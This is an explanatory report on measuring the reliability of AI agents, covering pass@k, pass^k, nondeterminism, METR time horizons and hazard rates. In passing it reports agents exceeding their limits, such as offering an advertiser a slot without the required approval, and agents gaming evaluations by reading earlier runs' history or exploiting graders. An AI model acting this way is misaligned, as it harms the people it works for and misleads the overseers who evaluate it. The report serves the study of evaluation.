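# Measuring the reliability of AI agents that succeed only part of the time

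## What it means for an agent to succeed part of the time

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. Agents can now finish many jobs that take a skilled person several hours, but they often don't succeed every time. The same agent may succeed at a task in the morning and fail at it in the afternoon, with the same instructions, tools and files. Researchers who work on agent reliability study how often this happens, on which tasks, and how much it matters to the people who rely on the result.

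Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines most of the working vocabulary. A task is a single test with fixed inputs and a stated criterion for success. A run is one complete attempt at a task (Anthropic calls it a "trial"). The scaffold is the software around the model that provides its tools, executes its tool calls, and returns the results for the next step. Any score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. The grader is the check that determines whether a run passed. For many tasks, it should examine the state of the world after the run rather than rely on the agent's account. For example, if an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

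### One task, three runs

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks in which an agent holds an office job for one simulated day. In one of them the agent is a television programming director. It starts the day with a name, a position, a mailbox and a folder of standing documents, but no to-do list. Then a network broadcast displaces a local show that matters to an advertiser. The agent has to correct the listings, send the new schedule to the department that places the commercials, and keep the control room and the newsroom informed. It also must not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing, a rule that follows from the advertiser's contract in the agent's files. Another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, plays all the colleagues. At the end of the day the same model grades what the run left behind on 12 checks, all of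 which must pass for the run to pass.

Barres and colleagues ran Astra 6.2, an OpenAI model and the strongest of the eleven they tested, through this day three times. One run passed every check. In the other two, the agent offered the advertiser a replacement slot by email before the sales manager had approved it. It later tried to withdraw the offer in one of those runs, but the grader still failed the run because the email had already been sent.

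Astra 6.2's ability to do this task can only be described as a probability. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines the per-task success probability, ρᵢ, as the chance that a fresh run of task *i* succeeds, given a fixed agent, scaffold and grader. Testers can't observe ρᵢ directly, so they run the task *N* times, count the successes *C*ᵢ, and use *C*ᵢ/*N* as an estimate. With three runs, the estimate is very imprecise. An agent would pass exactly one run in three about 24% of the time if its true probability were 10%, and about 19% of the time if it were 70%.

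The success rate, the number that usually appears in headlines, is averaged first over the runs of each task, then over the *M* tasks in the test.

success rate = (*C*₁/*N* + *C*₂/*N* + … + *C*_M/*N*) / *M*

Averaging twice is convenient, but it mixes two different reasons for scoring below 100%. Some tasks may be beyond the agent's ability, so it fails them every time, while it completes others on only some runs.

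### Three agents that each score 80%

Suppose three agents take a test of 100 tasks. Agent A always solves 80 of the tasks and never solves the other 20. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.8. Agent C always solves 60 and solves each of the other 40 half the time. All three have a success rate of 80%.

| | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved | Variance between tasks | Variance between runs |
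|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0 | 100 (probability 0.8) | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Agent C | 60 | 40 (probability 0.5) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The last two columns quantify the difference. Suppose we pick a task at random, run it once, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. For all three agents, the variance of that score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The law of total variance splits this into the variance of ρᵢ across tasks and the average of ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ), which is the noise that remains when the task stays the same. Agent A's 0.16 comes entirely from which task it gets, and Agent B's entirely from chance. Agent C has a success rate of 0.5 on 40 of the 100 tasks, so noise contributes 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10 and differences between tasks contribute the remaining 0.06.

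Distinguishing the three agents requires running each task more than once. With one run per task, Agent A would score exactly 80, Agent B would usually score within four points of 80, and Agent C within about three, so a score of 80 fits any of them.

Milletarì and Kundu show, however, that extra runs reduce only the noise between runs, and that a tester needs more tasks to reduce the uncertainty about whether the tasks represent the work people care about. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, treating the 400 results as if they came from 400 separate tasks gave a margin of error about a third of the correct size. For Agent A, a thousand more runs on the same 100 tasks would give a tester no new information.

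Agent A's users can learn which 20 tasks not to give it, but Agent B's users can't avoid its failures this way because any task may fail next time. The first criticism of average scores in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is that two agents can have the same accuracy even though one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails at random.

### The mixture in real agents

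Real agents with a 50% success rate fall somewhere between solving half of their tasks every time and solving each task half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of tasks agents can handle, illustrates this with GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that METR's fitted curve gave it a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a human expert that long. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and varied on the rest. If its success rate on the varying third averaged 50%, its overall rate would be 1/3 + 1/6, or one half, which is roughly what the horizon predicts.

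Newer models show the same mixture in different proportions. Barres and colleagues ran each of their tasks three times per agent, and these are three of the results, each model at its highest reasoning effort:

| Agent | Success rate | Solved in all three runs | Solved in some | Solved in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra 6.2 | 68.2% | 50.0% | 34.0% | 16.0% |
| Astra 6 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 21.0% | 39.0% |
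| Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 24.0% | 47.0% | 29.0% |

Astra 6 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 have nearly the same success rate. But Astra 6 is closer to Agent A, because it always passed or always failed most of its tasks, while Opus 5.5 had mixed results on almost half. *Bank-World* (2026), which gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks, shows a starker contrast between two models. A Gemini model passed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times. A model named Sol passed 20 at least once, and 8 of those every time.

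Whether an agent appears to "always" or "never" solve a task depends on how many times it is tested. METR runs each task six times. Agent B, which cannot be relied on to solve any task, would by luck succeed in all six runs on about 26 of its 100 tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) points out that an agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail all eight of its runs 43% of the time. In that work, a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. Modified versions of the agent then solved 7 of the 83, succeeding in 10 of 664 runs, and the experimenters attributed those successes to chance rather than to the modifications.

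An agent may also fail a task on every run because the test is faulty. Anthropic advises that when a leading model scores 0% over many runs, the task is most likely broken. Its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grader rejected "96.12" because it was checking for "96.124991…" and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After fixes to these faults and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. The "never" column therefore probably overstates the share of tasks that are beyond an agent, just as the "always" column probably overstates the share it can be trusted with.

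### Why identical runs differ

The most obvious reason an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next is that its software deliberately uses randomness. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it draws one at random using these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should give identical answers.

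A model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

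The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the usual routines add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Another user's request can therefore shift the last digits of a calculation, which is enough to change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. When Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that the order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate timing test.

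A small change in wording that would be harmless in a chat can make an agent fail, because an agent builds each step on the one before. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and traced one pair of runs in detail. The task was to add a method to the Paginator, a component of the web framework Django. Both runs used the same model at temperature 0, and their first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, the first run continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class and the second with a plan to check the Django source code. The first run then searched only one file, whose location it had assumed, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code, found the right place and passed.

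Across the twelve set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tried, the score from a single pass over the 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread, and for one model it lowered the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. Even perfect repeatability would not guarantee reliability. If Agent B became fully deterministic, each task would have the same outcome on every run, but nobody would know that outcome beforehand, and a small change in the wording of the request could change it.

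The world outside the model adds variation too. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous instructions, tool errors, time-outs and delays in outside services among the sources. Data left over from earlier runs can also skew results. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history from previous runs. But results can vary even when the environment starts out the same each time. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, resets that software to the same state before every run, and one model's score on one task still ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1.

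### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do, and reliability is what people can count on it to do. Agents B and C are more capable than Agent A because they can do every task at least some of the time. But Agent B is the least reliable of the three, because there is no task that people could hand to it without checking the result. Test designers measure both qualities. Pass@k measures capability as the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k measures reliability as the chance that all of them do. Anthropic describes how, as agents improve, a task that once tested whether an agent could do something at all later tests whether it still does so reliably.

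How much the gap matters depends largely on whether a person checks the result before it takes effect. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to their study, that tools whose output someone reviews get a reliability "discount". With a competent reviewer, a failure by Agent B takes some reading time and another run, which will succeed four times in five. Without a reviewer, 20 of every 100 results go out wrong, and nothing marks which ones. Agent A can still work unattended on its 80 tasks, and Agent C on its 60, if someone has run enough tests to identify those tasks.

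The programming director example shows why another run does not fix a mistake once the agent acts on its own. A sales manager who read the draft email could have stopped it. Without that review, the advertiser already has the offer, and a flawless second attempt would not withdraw it. This is why Barres and colleagues give weight to success in all three runs, since an agent at work has only one chance to get the workday right.

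Rabanser and colleagues raise a fair objection to their own argument: if the success rate is high enough, it may not matter whether the few remaining failures are predictable. They accept this in principle, but for unattended work with high stakes they put the threshold somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. Astra 6.2's success rate on everyday office work is 68.2%, far below that threshold.

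## Succeeding once in several tries and succeeding every time

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs at the same task, and pass^k (read as "pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* succeed, both follow from the per-task success probability ρ. If the runs are independent, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

pass^k = ρᵏ

Testers then average each number over all the tasks. When *k* is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As *k* grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. For example, a task that an agent solves half the time has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%. For very large *k*, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the agent can solve at all, and pass^k approaches the share that it never gets wrong.

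Pass@k became established in tests of models that write code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took the measure from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and worked out a better way to estimate it. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model, on 164 short programming problems, each with unit tests that run the code on known inputs and check the outputs. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems when given one attempt at each, and 70.2% when given 100. One problem in the paper had a 0.005 probability of success per attempt, which still gives a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

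*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the newer metric, pass^k, for work such as customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request correctly every time.

### Estimating both numbers from the same runs

Suppose an agent has made *n* runs at a task and *c* of them succeeded. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Of those choices, C(*c*, *k*) contain only successes and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain only failures. The estimates for the task are therefore:

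pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If an agent succeeds in 7 runs out of 10, for example, there are 120 ways to choose three runs. In 35 of them all three runs succeeded, and in one all three failed. The estimate of pass^3 is therefore 35/120, or 0.29, and the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120, or 0.99. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they would average out to the true value over many repetitions of the experiment. They require at least *k* runs per task. With exactly *k* runs per task, pass^k is the share of tasks on which every run succeeded.

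The simpler formula (*c*/*n*)ᵏ overestimates pass^k on average, slightly when there are many runs and seriously when there are few. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (Schmid, 2025), a popular explainer, gives it as the formula for pass^k. For the explainer's example of an agent that rebooks flights and succeeds 70 times in 100, the simpler formula gives a pass^3 of 0.343 and the unbiased formula gives 0.339. But if a task has a true success probability of 0.5 and a tester runs it three times, the simpler formula gives 0.25 on average, twice the true pass^3 of 0.125. This happens because, after cubing, a *c*/*n* that is too high by chance raises the average more than one that is equally too low reduces it.

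### Five repeats of one task and five different tasks

The three imaginary agents from the previous section share a success rate of 80%, but Agent A always solves the same 80 tasks, Agent B may fail at any task, and Agent C is uncertain on 40. With *k* set to 5, they look very different:

| | Success rate | Pass@5 | Pass^5 | All of five different tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
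| Agent B | 0.80 | 0.9997 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Agent C | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Estimating pass^5 from the success rate alone, as 0.8⁵ = 0.33, gives the correct value for Agent B but one that is far too low for the other two. Each of Agent A's tasks contributes either 1 or 0 to the average for every *k*, because the agent always solves it or never does. Requiring repeated success lowers the contribution only of tasks that an agent solves some of the time, and Agent A has none. In general, by Jensen's inequality, the average of ρᵏ over the tasks is at least as large as the average ρ raised to the power *k*. For *k* above 1, the two are equal only when every task is equally hard for the agent. Treating all tasks as equally hard when they are not overestimates pass@k. For pass@5, it gives 0.9997 for every agent, which is much too high for Agent A.

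The last column of the table gives the chance of completing five different tasks, which is what an agent at work usually has to do, whereas pass^5 covers five runs at one task. If the tasks come at random from a large supply with the same mix of difficulty, all three agents have a 0.8 chance of success on each task and a 0.8⁵ chance of completing all five. Agent A completes the set if none of the five belongs to the fifth of tasks it can't do, while Agent B could fail on any of them.

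So the plain success rate, rather than pass^k, predicts how often an agent will get through a day of mixed work without a mistake. Schmid interprets the 34.3% as the chance of handling three consecutive rebooking requests correctly. That is right if three customers send unrelated requests, but then the figure isn't pass^3. Pass^k indicates how many tasks people can depend on the agent to do. It is also the better forecast when the same request keeps arriving, as it might when a storm cancels a flight and 200 passengers all ask for the next one.

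### τ-bench and its successors

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. The agent works for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It must follow a written policy, and it can look up and change database records only through a set of tools. Another model, GPT-4, plays the customer from instructions that the agent doesn't see.

One of these customers, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must make exactly one change to the database, the return of the bottle, and its messages must contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation can otherwise take any course.

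Grading by the final database is quick and mostly objective, but it only works if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined those with low success rates for ambiguous instructions, but outside audits later found more errors in the answer key. The grading can also be too lenient. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step may still leave the database in the correct state and pass.

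The instructions and the starting database are the same in every run of a task, so only the wording of the conversation changes. Pass^k on τ-bench therefore measures whether the agent gets the same request right however the customer phrases it. In 2024 the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on 61.2% of runs in the shop and 35.2% at the airline. Its pass^8 in the shop was just under 25%, which Yao and colleagues rightly took as a sign of inconsistency. But if all the tasks had been equally hard for GPT-4o, pass^8 would have been 0.612⁸, or about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time.

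Those scores are now out of date. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom help desk where the customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide the customer through part of the repair. The best models now score about 99% on it, according to *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added a banking setting and phone calls. Voice agents scored between 26% and 38% on calls with realistic noise and interruptions, while text agents that reason first scored about 85%.

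The bank, τ-Banking, is much harder than the shop because the agent has to find the rules before it can follow them. They are spread over 698 documents, and an average task needs information from 18.6 of them. Some agents take all the correct actions and then fail by adding one that nobody asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a replacement card. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* tracks how the best score has changed:

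| Best model | Success rate | Pass^4 | Success rate to the fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (March 2026) | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (later in 2026) | 37.4% | 20.6% | 2.0% |

The last column, which assumes that all tasks are equally difficult, is too low by a factor of ten for GPT-5.5. Dividing pass^4 by the success rate gives the chance that an agent that has just succeeded at a task would also succeed on three more runs of it. That chance rose from 36% to 55%, although between the two measurements Sierra also changed how the agents could search the documents. An agent's first success is now better evidence that it can be relied on for that task, but still not strong evidence.

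More recent models have passed 50% on a single run. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The newest models may never get a score, since Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the test as a legacy evaluation.

### When pass@k misleads

The choice between the two measures can change which agent ranks first. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) introduced a test of 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, with five runs at each question and pass^5 as the main score. In August the best model, Claude Opus 5, got 54% of the questions right on all five runs. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 62.5%, or 50 questions, according to the current leaderboard, *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*. A smaller model, Inkling 2 Mini, solved at most 49 questions on all five runs but leads on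 pass@5. It solved 73 questions at least once, while Astra solved at most 68.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, gave a similar result. Models solved similar numbers of its 161 tasks at least once in three runs, but the top scorers were more consistent. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, solved 103 tasks in all three runs. Princeton's *Key Findings*, the web summary of the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k in every model tested.

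Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (January 2026) that people should rarely use pass@k for agents. He compares an agent to a 20-sided die that passes when it lands on one particular face. The die passes 5% of the time, yet its pass@100 is 99.4%. Brooker calls the measure "exponentially forgiving" because almost anything looks good at some *k*. People who use agents are much less forgiving, and conclude that an agent is junk if it works only once in ten tries. They also tend to need several steps in a row to work, which makes their standard closer to pass^k.

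The die exaggerates how much repeated attempts help. It behaves like a much worse Agent B, because every roll has the same chance of passing and enough rolls will always produce a pass. Real agents almost never solve some tasks, and those tasks usually still count as failures at any reasonable *k*. If Codex had solved every problem with a 28.8% chance on each try, its pass@100 would have been practically 100% instead of 70.2%.

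Brooker's objection about users is harder to answer, because a user with 100 attempts still has to find the good one. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this in 2021, when they described pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best attempt. In their experiments, an improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the experimenters used the unit tests to pick the answer. When they instead picked the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved only 44.5%, losing about five sixths of the gain from the extra attempts.

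The best defence of pass@k is that it is the right measure when a test that is accurate and easy to run can pick out the good run. Brooker also allows for this case, where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no human is in the loop.

Code with a good test suite comes close to meeting these conditions. Each run can work in its own copy of the program, and the tests can reject failures automatically, so nobody needs to look at them. The user receives one working program and doesn't care that four others were discarded. For this user, pass@5 is close to the real success rate of the five runs and the tests combined.

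It is only close because the tests may miss errors. The Codex evaluation used the same unit tests to pick an answer and to grade it, so a chosen answer was correct by definition. Suppose instead that a test suite accepts every good program but also one bad program in ten, and that the agent keeps trying until the suite accepts something. With Agent B, about 2% of the accepted programs would be wrong. With an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, like Brooker's die, about two thirds would be wrong, since it writes 19 bad programs for every good one. Imperfect tests therefore do the most harm when the agent rarely succeeds, which is also when a high pass@k most overstates the agent's reliability.

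An irreversible refund doesn't meet the conditions at all. If an agent sends money to the wrong customer, another run doesn't recover it and may repeat the mistake. Yao and colleagues found a milder case in the τ-bench shop, where the policy allows only one exchange per order. A customer wanted to exchange two items, but GPT-4o exchanged one straight away, which made it impossible to exchange the other. On the benchmark, the next run starts with a fresh database, so if it succeeds, pass@k counts the task as solved. In a real shop, the next run would start with the order's only exchange already used.

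The shop could avoid this by having the agent rehearse five times on a copy of the database and carrying out only the best version, if it had a way to identify that version. τ-bench can do so because it includes the correct outcome of every task, but nobody has written one down for a live customer's request. A manager could compare the five versions, but that brings back the checking that the agent was supposed to save. Without such a check, the number that matters to the customer is the chance of success on one run.

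### What retries cost and why they stop helping

Where a sound test does exist, a developer can build the retries into the agent: run, test, and run again after a failure, up to some limit. With a limit of five runs, the old agent's pass@5 becomes the new agent's success rate. The effect on the three imaginary agents, each doing its 100 tasks once, would be:

| | Runs used | Tasks solved | Pass^5 without retries | Pass^5 with retries |
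|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 180 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent B | 125 | almost 100 | 0.33 | 0.998 |
| Agent C | 138 | 99 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

Agent B goes from the least reliable of the three to the most reliable with 25% more runs. Agent A uses 80% more runs and gains nothing, because 100 of its 180 runs are on the 20 tasks it can't do.

These extra runs cost money. On τ-bench in 2024, a GPT-4o agent cost $0.38 per task, so five runs at a task it could not complete would have cost $1.90 and produced nothing. Extra runs also take time, and a customer waiting on the line may not accept an agent that starts again. Yao and colleagues left out methods where an agent reflects on a failed attempt and tries again, reasoning that a real agent has only one chance to serve a customer.

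Retries help less when the runs fail for the same reason. After Agent B fails at a task, its next run still has an 80% chance of success. After Agent A fails, its next run has no chance, because the failure shows that it can't do the task. Agent C fails only on its 40 uncertain tasks, so its next run after a failure has a 50% chance. For any agent, the chance that a retry works after one failure is the variance between runs from the previous section (the average of ρ(1 − ρ)) divided by the failure rate. For Agent C, that is 0.10/0.20, or 50%. With real agents, the chance usually falls with each further failure, because the task is more likely to be one they can't do.

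Inkling 2 Mini succeeds on 71.0% of single runs in the spreadsheet test, but it missed seven of the 80 questions even with five tries at each. If every question were equally hard for it, five tries would solve 99.8% of them, and it would be unlikely to miss even one.

An agent can fail a task repeatedly because of a misleading instruction, a missing file or a gap in the model's knowledge, none of which changes between runs. An agent that doesn't take in the rules will also tend to break the same rule each time. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline's policy from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, while the weaker GPT-3.5's fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, apparently because GPT-3.5 had made little use of the policy. On a task that depends on one of the policy's rules, GPT-3.5 would probably have made the same mistake in further runs.

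Retries help more when the runs differ from one another. Chen and colleagues increased the variety by raising the model's sampling temperature. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. The higher temperature made each attempt less likely to succeed, but the added variety made it more likely that at least one of the 100 would. A developer who tunes an agent for the best pass@100 therefore makes it worse for anyone who runs it only once.

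## How success falls as tasks get longer

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent has to get all of them right, and each step succeeds with probability *s*. If failures at different steps are independent, then:

chance of finishing = *s*ⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for pass^k, with steps in place of repeated runs. Doubling the number of steps squares the chance of finishing, so an agent with a 50% chance at one length has a 25% chance at twice that length.

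Small improvements in per-step reliability also compound. At 99% per step, the chance of finishing falls to about 50% after 69 steps, and at 99.5%, after 138. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the agent can finish half the time, even though a test of single steps would barely distinguish 99% from 99.5%. METR gave a similar reason for studying task length in its announcement *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), writing that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any single action.

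### Recovering from mistakes

Under the formula, one mistake fails the whole task, but agents often notice their mistakes, for instance when a program they have just written crashes. If an agent immediately repairs nine in ten of its errors, the formula still applies, but *s* rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps no longer gives the chance of completing a task if the agent can repair earlier mistakes. The task then succeeds as long as nothing is still wrong at the end. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 1% chance of introducing a fault into sound work and a 9% chance of repairing faulty work. Its chance of success levels off at about 90%, which it has reached by 100 steps and keeps at 1,000. Without repairs, the chance after 1,000 steps would be 0.004%.

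Some mistakes can't be repaired. The programming director in the first section, for example, could not unsend its offer to the advertiser. If an agent makes one irreversible mistake per 1,000 steps on average, its chance of making none falls from 90% over 100 steps to 37% over 1,000, however well it repairs its other mistakes.

The benefit of splitting a long task into short ones comes from checking the work between the parts. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, recommend splitting as the most effective way to make agents more reliable. In their tests, DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of short tasks and 79.8% of very long ones, and they estimate that splitting could raise the second figure to the first. But if a very long task became four short ones that all had to succeed, the chance of finishing would be 0.929⁴, or 74%, which is lower than the 79.8% for the undivided task. If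 a test caught every failed part and the agent got one more independent try at it, the chance would be 98%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Steps are hard to count, and an agent may divide a job differently from a person, so METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

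To measure how long a task is, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to do it as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person one hour and another person four hours would have a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR introduced in January 2026 had no valid timings, so an expert's estimate was used instead.

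Next, an agent attempts each task several times, and a grader marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also look for attempts that passed by exploiting the grader and rescore them if necessary.

METR then fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the predicted chance of success is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, with two parameters. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is one half. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the length divides the odds of success by 2^β. METR estimates both parameters separately for each agent, choosing the values that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

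Finally, METR solves the equation for *t* to get the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*p*-horizon = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For the 80% horizon, the bracket equals 1/4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The first is about four times the second, so β is about 1.

The horizon refers to the time a task takes a person, not the agent. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are also new to the task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because they can be split among a thousand workers. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that only makes sense to someone who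 remembers the earlier ones.

### Horizons from minutes to a working week

The table shows how the 50% horizon grew over three years. The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 release of the larger suite. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR employee.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
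| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, cited in the first section, was measured on the older suite of 170 tasks. The same model's horizon was more than 50% longer on a new set of tasks.

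The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR had too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May 2026 it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people far longer than any in the original suite, and tasks that require judgement, on which models did worse. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that the strongest recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about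 a working week.

The 50% horizon has also been growing faster. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. In METR's January data, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

An agent with a 50% horizon of a 40-hour working week would have a much shorter 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, while Opus 4.6's was roughly a twelfth, at about an hour. At those ratios, the agent's 80% horizon would be 10 hours or a little over 3 hours.

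### Constant and declining hazard rates

METR's logistic curve describes the fall in success without explaining it. The philosopher Toby Ord offered an explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord used the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, then:

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

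This is *s*ⁿ again, with each minute of human work as a step. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't complete a two-day task simply by working for two days. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

With a constant hazard rate, the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is about a third of it, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate is 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error. Ord judged that the half-life curve fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve did, while using one parameter instead of two.

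A constant hazard rate fitted people's results less well. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would give them a 6% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for agents as well. The reason was an analysis from January by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying when machines fail or patients die:

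*p* = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

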